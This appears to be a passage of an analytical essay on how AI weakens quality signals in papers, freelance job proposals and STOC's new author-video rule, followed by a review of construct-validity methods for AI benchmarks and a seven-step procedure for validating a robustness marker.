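These results do not contradict the reversal. Bekkerman and colleagues tracked averages across all papers without comparing writing with quality, and average complexity could stay constant even if its relationship with quality reversed. They also interpret the growing density of technical terms as a sign that AI has not diluted scientific writing, but a language model can produce technical terms as easily as long sentences.

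They also found that use of the word "delve", a well-known sign of AI writing, peaked in 2024 and fell sharply in 2025 as models changed and authors became aware of it. A detector based on GPT-3.5's word frequencies would probably miss more of the AI-assisted papers written today.

### Job applications

Employers on freelance platforms choose between strangers, often within minutes. *Making Talk Cheap* treats their written proposals as signals in Spence's sense. It covers 2.7 million applications to about 61,000 coding jobs on Freelancer.com from January 2021 to July 2024. A language model scored proposals from 0 to 18, mainly for how closely they responded to the job description. Apparent tailoring did not count toward the score if a proposal was almost identical to another by the same worker.

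Before ChatGPT's release, raising this score by one standard deviation improved an applicant's chances as much as lowering the price by $25.67, on jobs with budgets of $30 to $250. By the spring of 2024, the same relative improvement was worth $14.85. Scores varied more across proposals than before, but employers paid less attention to the differences.

They had good reason to, because before ChatGPT each extra point was associated with a 1.7-percentage-point higher chance that a hired worker would finish the job with a five-star rating. Afterwards the estimate was almost exactly zero, with a 95% interval of about half a percentage point either way, which rules out a relationship as strong as the earlier one. Both estimates cover only hired workers, so they may not apply to the other applicants.

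The time a worker spent on an application still predicted a good result. In both periods, doubling the time between opening the job post and applying was associated with a three-percentage-point higher chance of five-star completion, after accounting for the proposal's score and other visible information. Employers can't see that time, and now that many workers write proposals with AI, they can no longer reliably infer it from the text.

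Before ChatGPT, workers spent an average of less than a minute and a half on each application, but that was enough time to keep this signal informative, because it separated people who had read the job description from those who hadn't.

Galdin and Silbert also simulated the earlier market without informative proposals. In the simulation, employers hired workers in the top fifth for ability 19% less often and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often. These figures depend on the assumption that abler workers find it easier to write good proposals, and on estimates of ability based partly on the effort workers put into them. The simulation removes only the signal from proposals, so it leaves out other effects of AI, such as making the hired workers more productive.

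Experiments can provide the missing random assignment. *Labor market signals* (2026) reports two field experiments in which language models improved cover letters, especially those of weaker applicants, but did not lead to more interview invitations. The improvements were mostly in standard passages that had less influence on recruiters. Recruiters who learned that applicants were using AI placed more value on good letters written by people. A good letter can therefore keep some value as a marker if recruiters can tell who wrote it, which is becoming harder.

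In *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, a conversation published by Empiricrafting, Bo Cowgill argues that AI can make strong and weak candidates harder to tell apart by their written applications under some conditions and easier under others. If strong candidates benefit much more from AI than weak ones do, their applications could stand out more than before. Evidence from Freelancer.com suggests that AI makes candidates there harder to tell apart.

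### A video from the author

The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has tried to replace a failing marker. A paper that solved an important problem used to be good evidence that its authors understood it. According to STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*, AI has made it much easier to produce such papers without that understanding. The committee worries that some authors giving talks won't be able to answer basic questions about their own work.

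Authors submitting to STOC 2027 therefore have to provide a 20- to 30-minute video explaining the paper's main ideas and how it differs from earlier work. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* require at least one listed author to give the talk and appear in the recording. Authors may use AI to prepare slides or organise the talk, but not to generate the presentation itself. Reviewers don't have to watch the video, but they may reject a paper solely because the talk is poor.

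Other new rules limit each author to five submissions, attach authors' names to their papers during review and make all submissions public. STOC's public list for 2027 contains 1,665 papers, compared with about 800 submitted to each of the previous two conferences. The rules evidently didn't prevent a large increase, though nobody knows how many papers would have arrived without them.

Whether the video is a good marker depends on what reviewers infer from it. It can't show that a proof is correct, because an author can clearly explain a proof that contains a mistake. It comes close to an index of whether an author can give a talk about the paper, since a genuine recording of a good talk demonstrates that ability. It is harder to tell from the video whether an author understands the paper, because authors choose what to explain and nobody can interrupt with a question.

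An author who doesn't understand a paper could ask a language model for a script and read it aloud. A 25-minute talk is about 3,500 words, which a model can write in a minute or two, so most of the time goes into an afternoon of rehearsal and recording. That takes longer than polishing a paper with AI, but it may be no longer than an honest author spends. Huiberts (2026), in *The STOC Video*, describes spending half a week on a video for an earlier conference, when STOC was collecting them so that people could see talks without travelling. The committee doesn't ask for polished production, and it shouldn't treat polish as evidence of understanding, because an author can spend time on graphics without understanding the proof.

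Presenting a paper on video is riskier for someone unfamiliar with the mathematics, mainly because a specialist might notice within minutes if they stress the wrong step or skip the difficult part. This works only if reviewers watch the videos. Playing every video once would take about 700 hours, or seven hours for each of the committee's 99 members, which is feasible but a lot to add to reading the papers. Publishing authors' names is another deterrent, but it probably has the most effect on established researchers with reputations to lose, who are not the committee's main concern.

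For now, the video is probably harder to fake than a well-written paper, and hard enough to discourage people who submit AI-generated work with little effort. It is unlikely to stop a determined author, and the advantage may last only a few conferences. Models will write scripts that cover what a specialist looks for, and software that imitates a person's face and voice could remove the need to rehearse. AI tutors could also make studying a paper almost as quick as rehearsing a script. More authors may then learn the material properly, and the requirement would improve understanding instead of encouraging imitation.

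Live questions would be harder to prepare for, especially in person, where an author can't easily consult a model, but they would also take far more of the reviewers' time. Researchers whose papers are accepted will face live questions anyway at the conference in June 2027, so the committee can compare how well they answer with how well they presented on video. STOC describes the new rules as experiments, and that comparison would be one of the few direct tests of whether the video works.

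## Reviews and methods for testing whether a measure is valid

A video talk is a good measure of understanding only if authors who do well on video also understand their papers. Psychologists have the same problem with tests of intelligence and personality, which they can't observe directly. They developed the idea of construct validity to deal with this problem, and AI researchers have begun to apply the idea to benchmarks. The same methods work for any marker of robustness.

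### What reviewers found in 445 benchmarks

Bean and colleagues started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. Of these, 2,189 mentioned benchmarks and language models in the title or abstract. GPT-4o mini screened out off-topic papers, leaving 522, and 29 expert reviewers kept 445 of them. For each paper, a reviewer answered questions about what the benchmark's creators wanted to measure, which tasks they chose, how they scored the tasks and what they concluded.

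| Weakness | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| No definition of the property | 21.8% |
| Questions chosen only because they were easy to obtain | 12.3% |
| Questions chosen partly for that reason | 27.0% |
| No evidence offered that the benchmark measures the property | 46.6% |
| No uncertainty estimate or statistical test | 84.0% |

Of the papers that defined the property, 47.8% used a definition that other researchers would dispute. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

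These figures are approximate. Two reviewers independently read 46 of the papers, and their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The sample leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review. A paper that offers no evidence of validity may still describe a valid benchmark. For example, Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K generally valid for school mathematics, although its creators didn't analyse the models' errors.

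The missing statistics matter when comparing two models. If a model gets 80% on 500 questions, the 95% confidence interval extends about 3.5 percentage points either way, so another model that gets 82% may be no better.

Bean and colleagues' eight recommendations are that benchmark creators define the property they want to measure, measure nothing else, choose representative questions, acknowledge the limits of reused data, prepare for contamination, report uncertainty, analyse errors and explain why the benchmark is valid. About a fifth of the benchmarks also measure formatting, because they require a special output format and a model can lose points for it when its answer is right. Reused questions can also be unrepresentative. Questions from AIME, the school mathematics competition, use numbers that students can handle without a calculator, so a model's score on them wouldn't predict how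 it does with larger numbers.

### Five kinds of validity

Suppose a company sells a "thoroughness score" as a marker of robustness to rewording. An AI judge reads a model's answers to 200 customer questions and rates how carefully each seems to address its question.

Face validity is whether a measure looks reasonable at first sight. The thoroughness score has some face validity, since a model that understands a question well might both answer it thoroughly and handle other wordings. Content validity is whether a measure covers every important part of the property it is meant to measure. The score has poor content validity because the judge sees only one wording of each question.

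The other three kinds require data. Convergent validity means the score agrees with other measures of the same property, and discriminant validity means it doesn't agree too closely with measures of different properties. Criterion validity means the score predicts the outcome people care about, such as how often customers get wrong answers when they ask in their own words.

Suppose the company scores 100 independent models and finds these correlations:

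| Thoroughness score compared with | Correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| A test with paraphrased questions | 0.3 | 0.11 to 0.47 |
| A separate test with questions reworded by customers | 0.3 | 0.11 to 0.47 |
| Length and formatting of the answers | 0.8 | 0.72 to 0.86 |

The score fails the convergent check because it shares only 9% of its variation with either robustness test, and it fails the discriminant check because it shares 64% with polish.

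Noise in the two robustness tests could explain why the thoroughness score correlates with them at only 0.3 if the tests disagreed with each other. Suppose instead that they correlate at 0.7. If both measure the same property with unrelated errors, each has a correlation of √0.7, or about 0.84, with that property. The thoroughness score's correlation with the property would then be 0.3/0.84, or about 0.36, which is still low.

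Suppose also that length and formatting correlate at 0.35 with each robustness test. Among models whose answers match in length and formatting, the partial correlation between the thoroughness score and either test would be only about 0.04. Counting words and headings is free and would give a buyer a slightly better guide to robustness than the thoroughness score.

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran both checks on 56 benchmarks, using results from 53 models. They grouped the benchmarks by the concept each was meant to measure and compared how they ranked the models. Benchmarks for bias, or for refusing harmful requests, often failed the convergent check, with some correlations within each group close to zero or negative. Reasoning and knowledge benchmarks failed the discriminant check because their rankings correlated about as strongly across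 the two groups as within them.

In a regression, a shared scoring format predicted similar rankings about twice as strongly as a shared concept did (0.275 against 0.138). When Desai and colleagues compared only AI judges with all other formats, the effect of sharing a concept disappeared.

One of the benchmarks, BBQ, tests for social bias. In a typical question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model is asked who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A model might answer "John" because it is biased or because it reasons badly. BBQ's accuracy score correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, by 0.15 on average. According to Desai and colleagues, this score is often the only bias result that developers report for new commercial models.

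A low correlation doesn't always mean that a benchmark is faulty, because "bias", like "robustness", may cover several different properties.

### Models of hidden abilities

With dozens of tests, comparing correlations pair by pair becomes unwieldy. A latent-variable model assumes that a few hidden abilities, called factors, produce all the scores:

$$x = Lf + e$$

Here x is the list of one AI model's scores, f its hidden abilities, and e the error specific to each test. The numbers in L, called loadings, measure how strongly each test depends on each ability. A valid marker of robustness should have a large loading on robustness and small loadings on everything else.

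Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, fitted such a model to the scores of 4,395 language models on 19 sets of puzzles. One factor accounted for 72% of the variation that the tests shared, and it tracked the models' size (R² = 0.47). Kearns suspected that the supposed ability was mostly a stand-in for size, and proposed a model in which the number of parameters n influences the abilities directly:

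$$f = w\log n + u$$

Here w is the effect of size and u is whatever size doesn't explain. The proposal also relates abilities to scores with an S-shaped curve instead of a straight line. In the new model, three factors replaced the dominant one, and they explain 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variation.

Kearns takes this as evidence that the dominant factor was an illusion created by size. But a version with the S-shaped curve and no size term gave almost the same split (41%, 37% and 14%), so the curve probably produced the result. The new model also predicted left-out puzzle sets with a lower average error than a rival method, 1.16 against 1.47, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.64), and a single puzzle set accounts for about 70% of it. The method is a sensible way to state what a valid marker should look like, but its advantage over simpler methods is unproven.

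Two reasonable statistical tests can also give opposite answers. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, used 96 combinations of model and settings to test whether four benchmarks that imitate paid work measure anything distinct from eight others. The four did not form their own factor under a rule fixed in advance. But a three-factor summary predicted scores on a left-out work benchmark better than a single average did (R² of 0.81 against 0.77).

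The second result is weaker evidence than it looks that the work benchmarks are special. The three factors also improved predictions for the other eight benchmarks, by slightly more on average, and their advantage reversed when Zhu used prediction methods based on decision trees. Zhu recommends running both tests and stating which one a benchmark passed. Release date alone accounted for about half of the variation in the main factor, so release date, like general capability, is a possible confounder.

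### Stating what the property should go with

A latent-variable model identifies tests whose scores correlate, but researchers still have to decide what those tests have in common. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, argues that researchers should start with a theory. A nomological network, which the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl introduced in 1955, is a theory of what a property should and should not correlate with. In Freiesleben's example, reasoning should correlate with working memory but not with emotional intelligence. Researchers then build tests, measure many models and compare the results with the theory.

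A network for robustness to rewording might predict that a valid measure correlates strongly with accuracy on customers' own phrasing, positively with the variety of language in the training data, and weakly with answer length. The thoroughness score would contradict the predictions about accuracy and answer length.

When a prediction fails, the data alone don't show whether the marker or the theory is wrong. Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmark first, because benchmark design is still immature. That is a sensible default, since otherwise the company could defend its score by deciding that robust models write longer answers. Anyone who revises the theory should test the new version on models not used in the revision.

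Freiesleben and Kearns disagree about where the theory should come from. Freiesleben would start with a leading theory of human abilities, so that words like "reasoning" keep their ordinary meaning. Kearns considers this misguided because language models differ too much from people. For example, size predicts test scores for models but not for people. The dispute matters less for robustness, which researchers can define without human psychology.

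*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) uses an argument-based approach, which treats validity as a feature of a conclusion drawn from a score, not of the test itself. The evaluator states the conclusion, lists the conditions that would justify it, collects evidence for and against each condition, and narrows the conclusion to fit the evidence.

Freiesleben and Zezulka's main example is ImageNet, where models did 11% to 14% worse on newly collected photos but kept their ranking. About 20% of the original photos also have more than one plausible label. They therefore draw conclusions only about how models rank, not how accurate they are.

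The approaches lead to different conclusions about something that predicts robustness without measuring it. Suppose newer models are usually more robust to rewording. Under the argument-based approach, a buyer with good evidence of this pattern could validly use release date to choose a model. In a nomological network, release date would correlate with robustness but would not be a measure of it. The psychologist Denny Borsboom defends a still stricter, causal account, in which a measure is valid only if the property exists and differences in it cause differences in the score. Freiesleben rejects that standard for language models because nobody can yet show that abilities such as reasoning exist inside them as distinct causes.

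Freiesleben objects that the argument-based approach gives little help in working out what the property is. A buyer making a single choice often does not need to know. A theory of the property becomes important once developers target the marker, because a developer could relaunch an old model with a new date. It is also necessary for any claim that a model is robust in general, since no set of tests covers every possible change. Freiesleben and Zezulka regard the approaches as complementary, and an evaluator can use a network to define the property and an argument to justify each use of the score.

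### Averages that hide weak groups

Even a valid measure can mislead when people see only its average. If 80% of the questions in a biology test are about microbes and the rest are about plants and animals, a model can score 82% overall by getting 90% of the microbe questions right but only 50% of the others. A model might also lose only 2 points on average when users reword their questions, but lose 20 points for the tenth of users who write in a second language.

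Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025), in *The Flaw of Averages*, propose a measure called HARMONY to warn of this. It first sorts a benchmark's questions into k groups, then calculates

$$p_i \propto w_i\,e^{-((a_i-\mu)/b)^2} \qquad H = -\frac{1}{\log k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} p_i\log p_i$$

where wᵢ is a group's share of the questions, aᵢ the model's accuracy on it, μ the overall accuracy and b a scale based on how much the groups differ. The weights pᵢ add up to 1. H is 1 if all groups have equal weight and close to 0 if one dominates, as in the biology example.

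Uzunoğlu and colleagues applied HARMONY to 19 benchmarks and 36 models. When they removed overly similar questions to balance the benchmarks, accuracy often changed significantly on PubMedQA, a medical test, but stayed fairly stable on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions.

The formula can give a perfect score to a model whose performance is very uneven. Suppose a benchmark has two groups of equal size, and a model gets 90% right in one and 10% in the other. Both groups are 40 points from the average of 50%, so they get equal weight and H is a perfect 1. Uzunoğlu and colleagues recommend HARMONY as a complement to results for each group, which are still needed to detect gaps like this one.

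A small group's score can be low by chance. If a model's true accuracy is 80% in each of 20 groups, and each group has 50 questions, its lowest group score will average about 69%. An evaluator who finds a low-scoring group should test it again with new questions.

### Signs of rigour that people mistake for quality

Evaluations have quality markers of their own, such as repeated experiments and analysis plans fixed in advance. In *Stop Treating Metascientific Heuristics as Quality Filters in AI Review*, Hullman (2026) criticises proposals for AI reviewers that score scientific papers on such features. Hullman accepts AI checks for fake citations or for results that the paper's own code can't reproduce. A paper that fails these checks has a serious problem, but its conclusions can still be wrong if it passes.

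Replication can't detect an error that every repetition shares. If a model trained on the test questions, its score will be inflated each time somebody runs the test. A real improvement can also fail to replicate because the benchmark is too small. If 90 of 100 ways of analysing some data give the same result, that doesn't make the result 90% likely to be true, because all 100 may depend on the same bad measurement.

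Hullman also used a statistical model fitted to psychology studies to calculate how much two of these signs, successful replication and statistical significance, would help a reviewer. Both helped to identify results with a strong signal relative to noise, but neither helped to decide whether an effect's reported direction was correct.

The paper argues a position and doesn't measure how often AI reviewers make bad decisions for this reason. Still, the recommendations from Bean and colleagues could have the same problem. A company could add confidence intervals and a page about validity to its thoroughness score, and a reviewer who only checks that these items are present would rate it more highly. Hullman proposes writing down what each sign is supposed to indicate, which decision it will inform, what assumption connects the two, when that assumption fails and how people will adapt.

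### A procedure for validating a marker

The following steps combine these methods with the experiments and field studies described earlier. Those that need the fewest resources come first, so that an evaluator can reject a bad marker early.

1. Name the robustness. State what should stay stable, what will change, how far it may change and how much loss is acceptable. For the thoroughness score, this could be that accuracy falls by no more than 2 points when customers use their own wording.

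2. State the predicted relations. Before collecting data, write down which measures the marker should go with, which it shouldn't, and what result would count as failure. One could require a correlation of at least 0.6 with two separately built rewording tests and at most 0.3 with answer length. Zhu fixed thresholds in this way and reported the two predictions that failed.

3. Compare across models with capability held fixed. Use models with similar benchmark scores and release dates, or adjust for both, and count close relatives as one model. Aim for at least 50 independent models. Report the weakest groups as well as the average.

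4. Intervene on the marker. Raise it without doing anything else that should improve robustness, then measure robustness. A cheap version for the thoroughness score is to have another program pad the answers. The model hasn't changed, so if the score rises, it is measuring something other than robustness. Where the marker depends on how a network works inside, the evaluator may have to train a network for the marker alone.

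5. Apply optimisation pressure. Pick the highest scorer from 10, 100 and 1,000 candidates, or train a model to raise the marker, and measure robustness at each stage with a test that played no part in the selection. If robustness stops rising at 100 candidates, don't rely on the marker to choose among 1,000. Include the easiest trick a developer might use.

6. Check against use. Compare the marker with what happens to real users, including those in small groups. Follow some models that scored badly too, because a sample of approved models can't show how many good ones the marker rejected.

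7. Set a date for retesting. Six months is a reasonable default for a marker that buyers rely on, given how often new models appear. Retest sooner if the questions leak, if a new kind of model appears or if marker scores rise while results on fresh robustness tests stay flat. Use new questions each time, and stop using the marker if the date passes without a retest.
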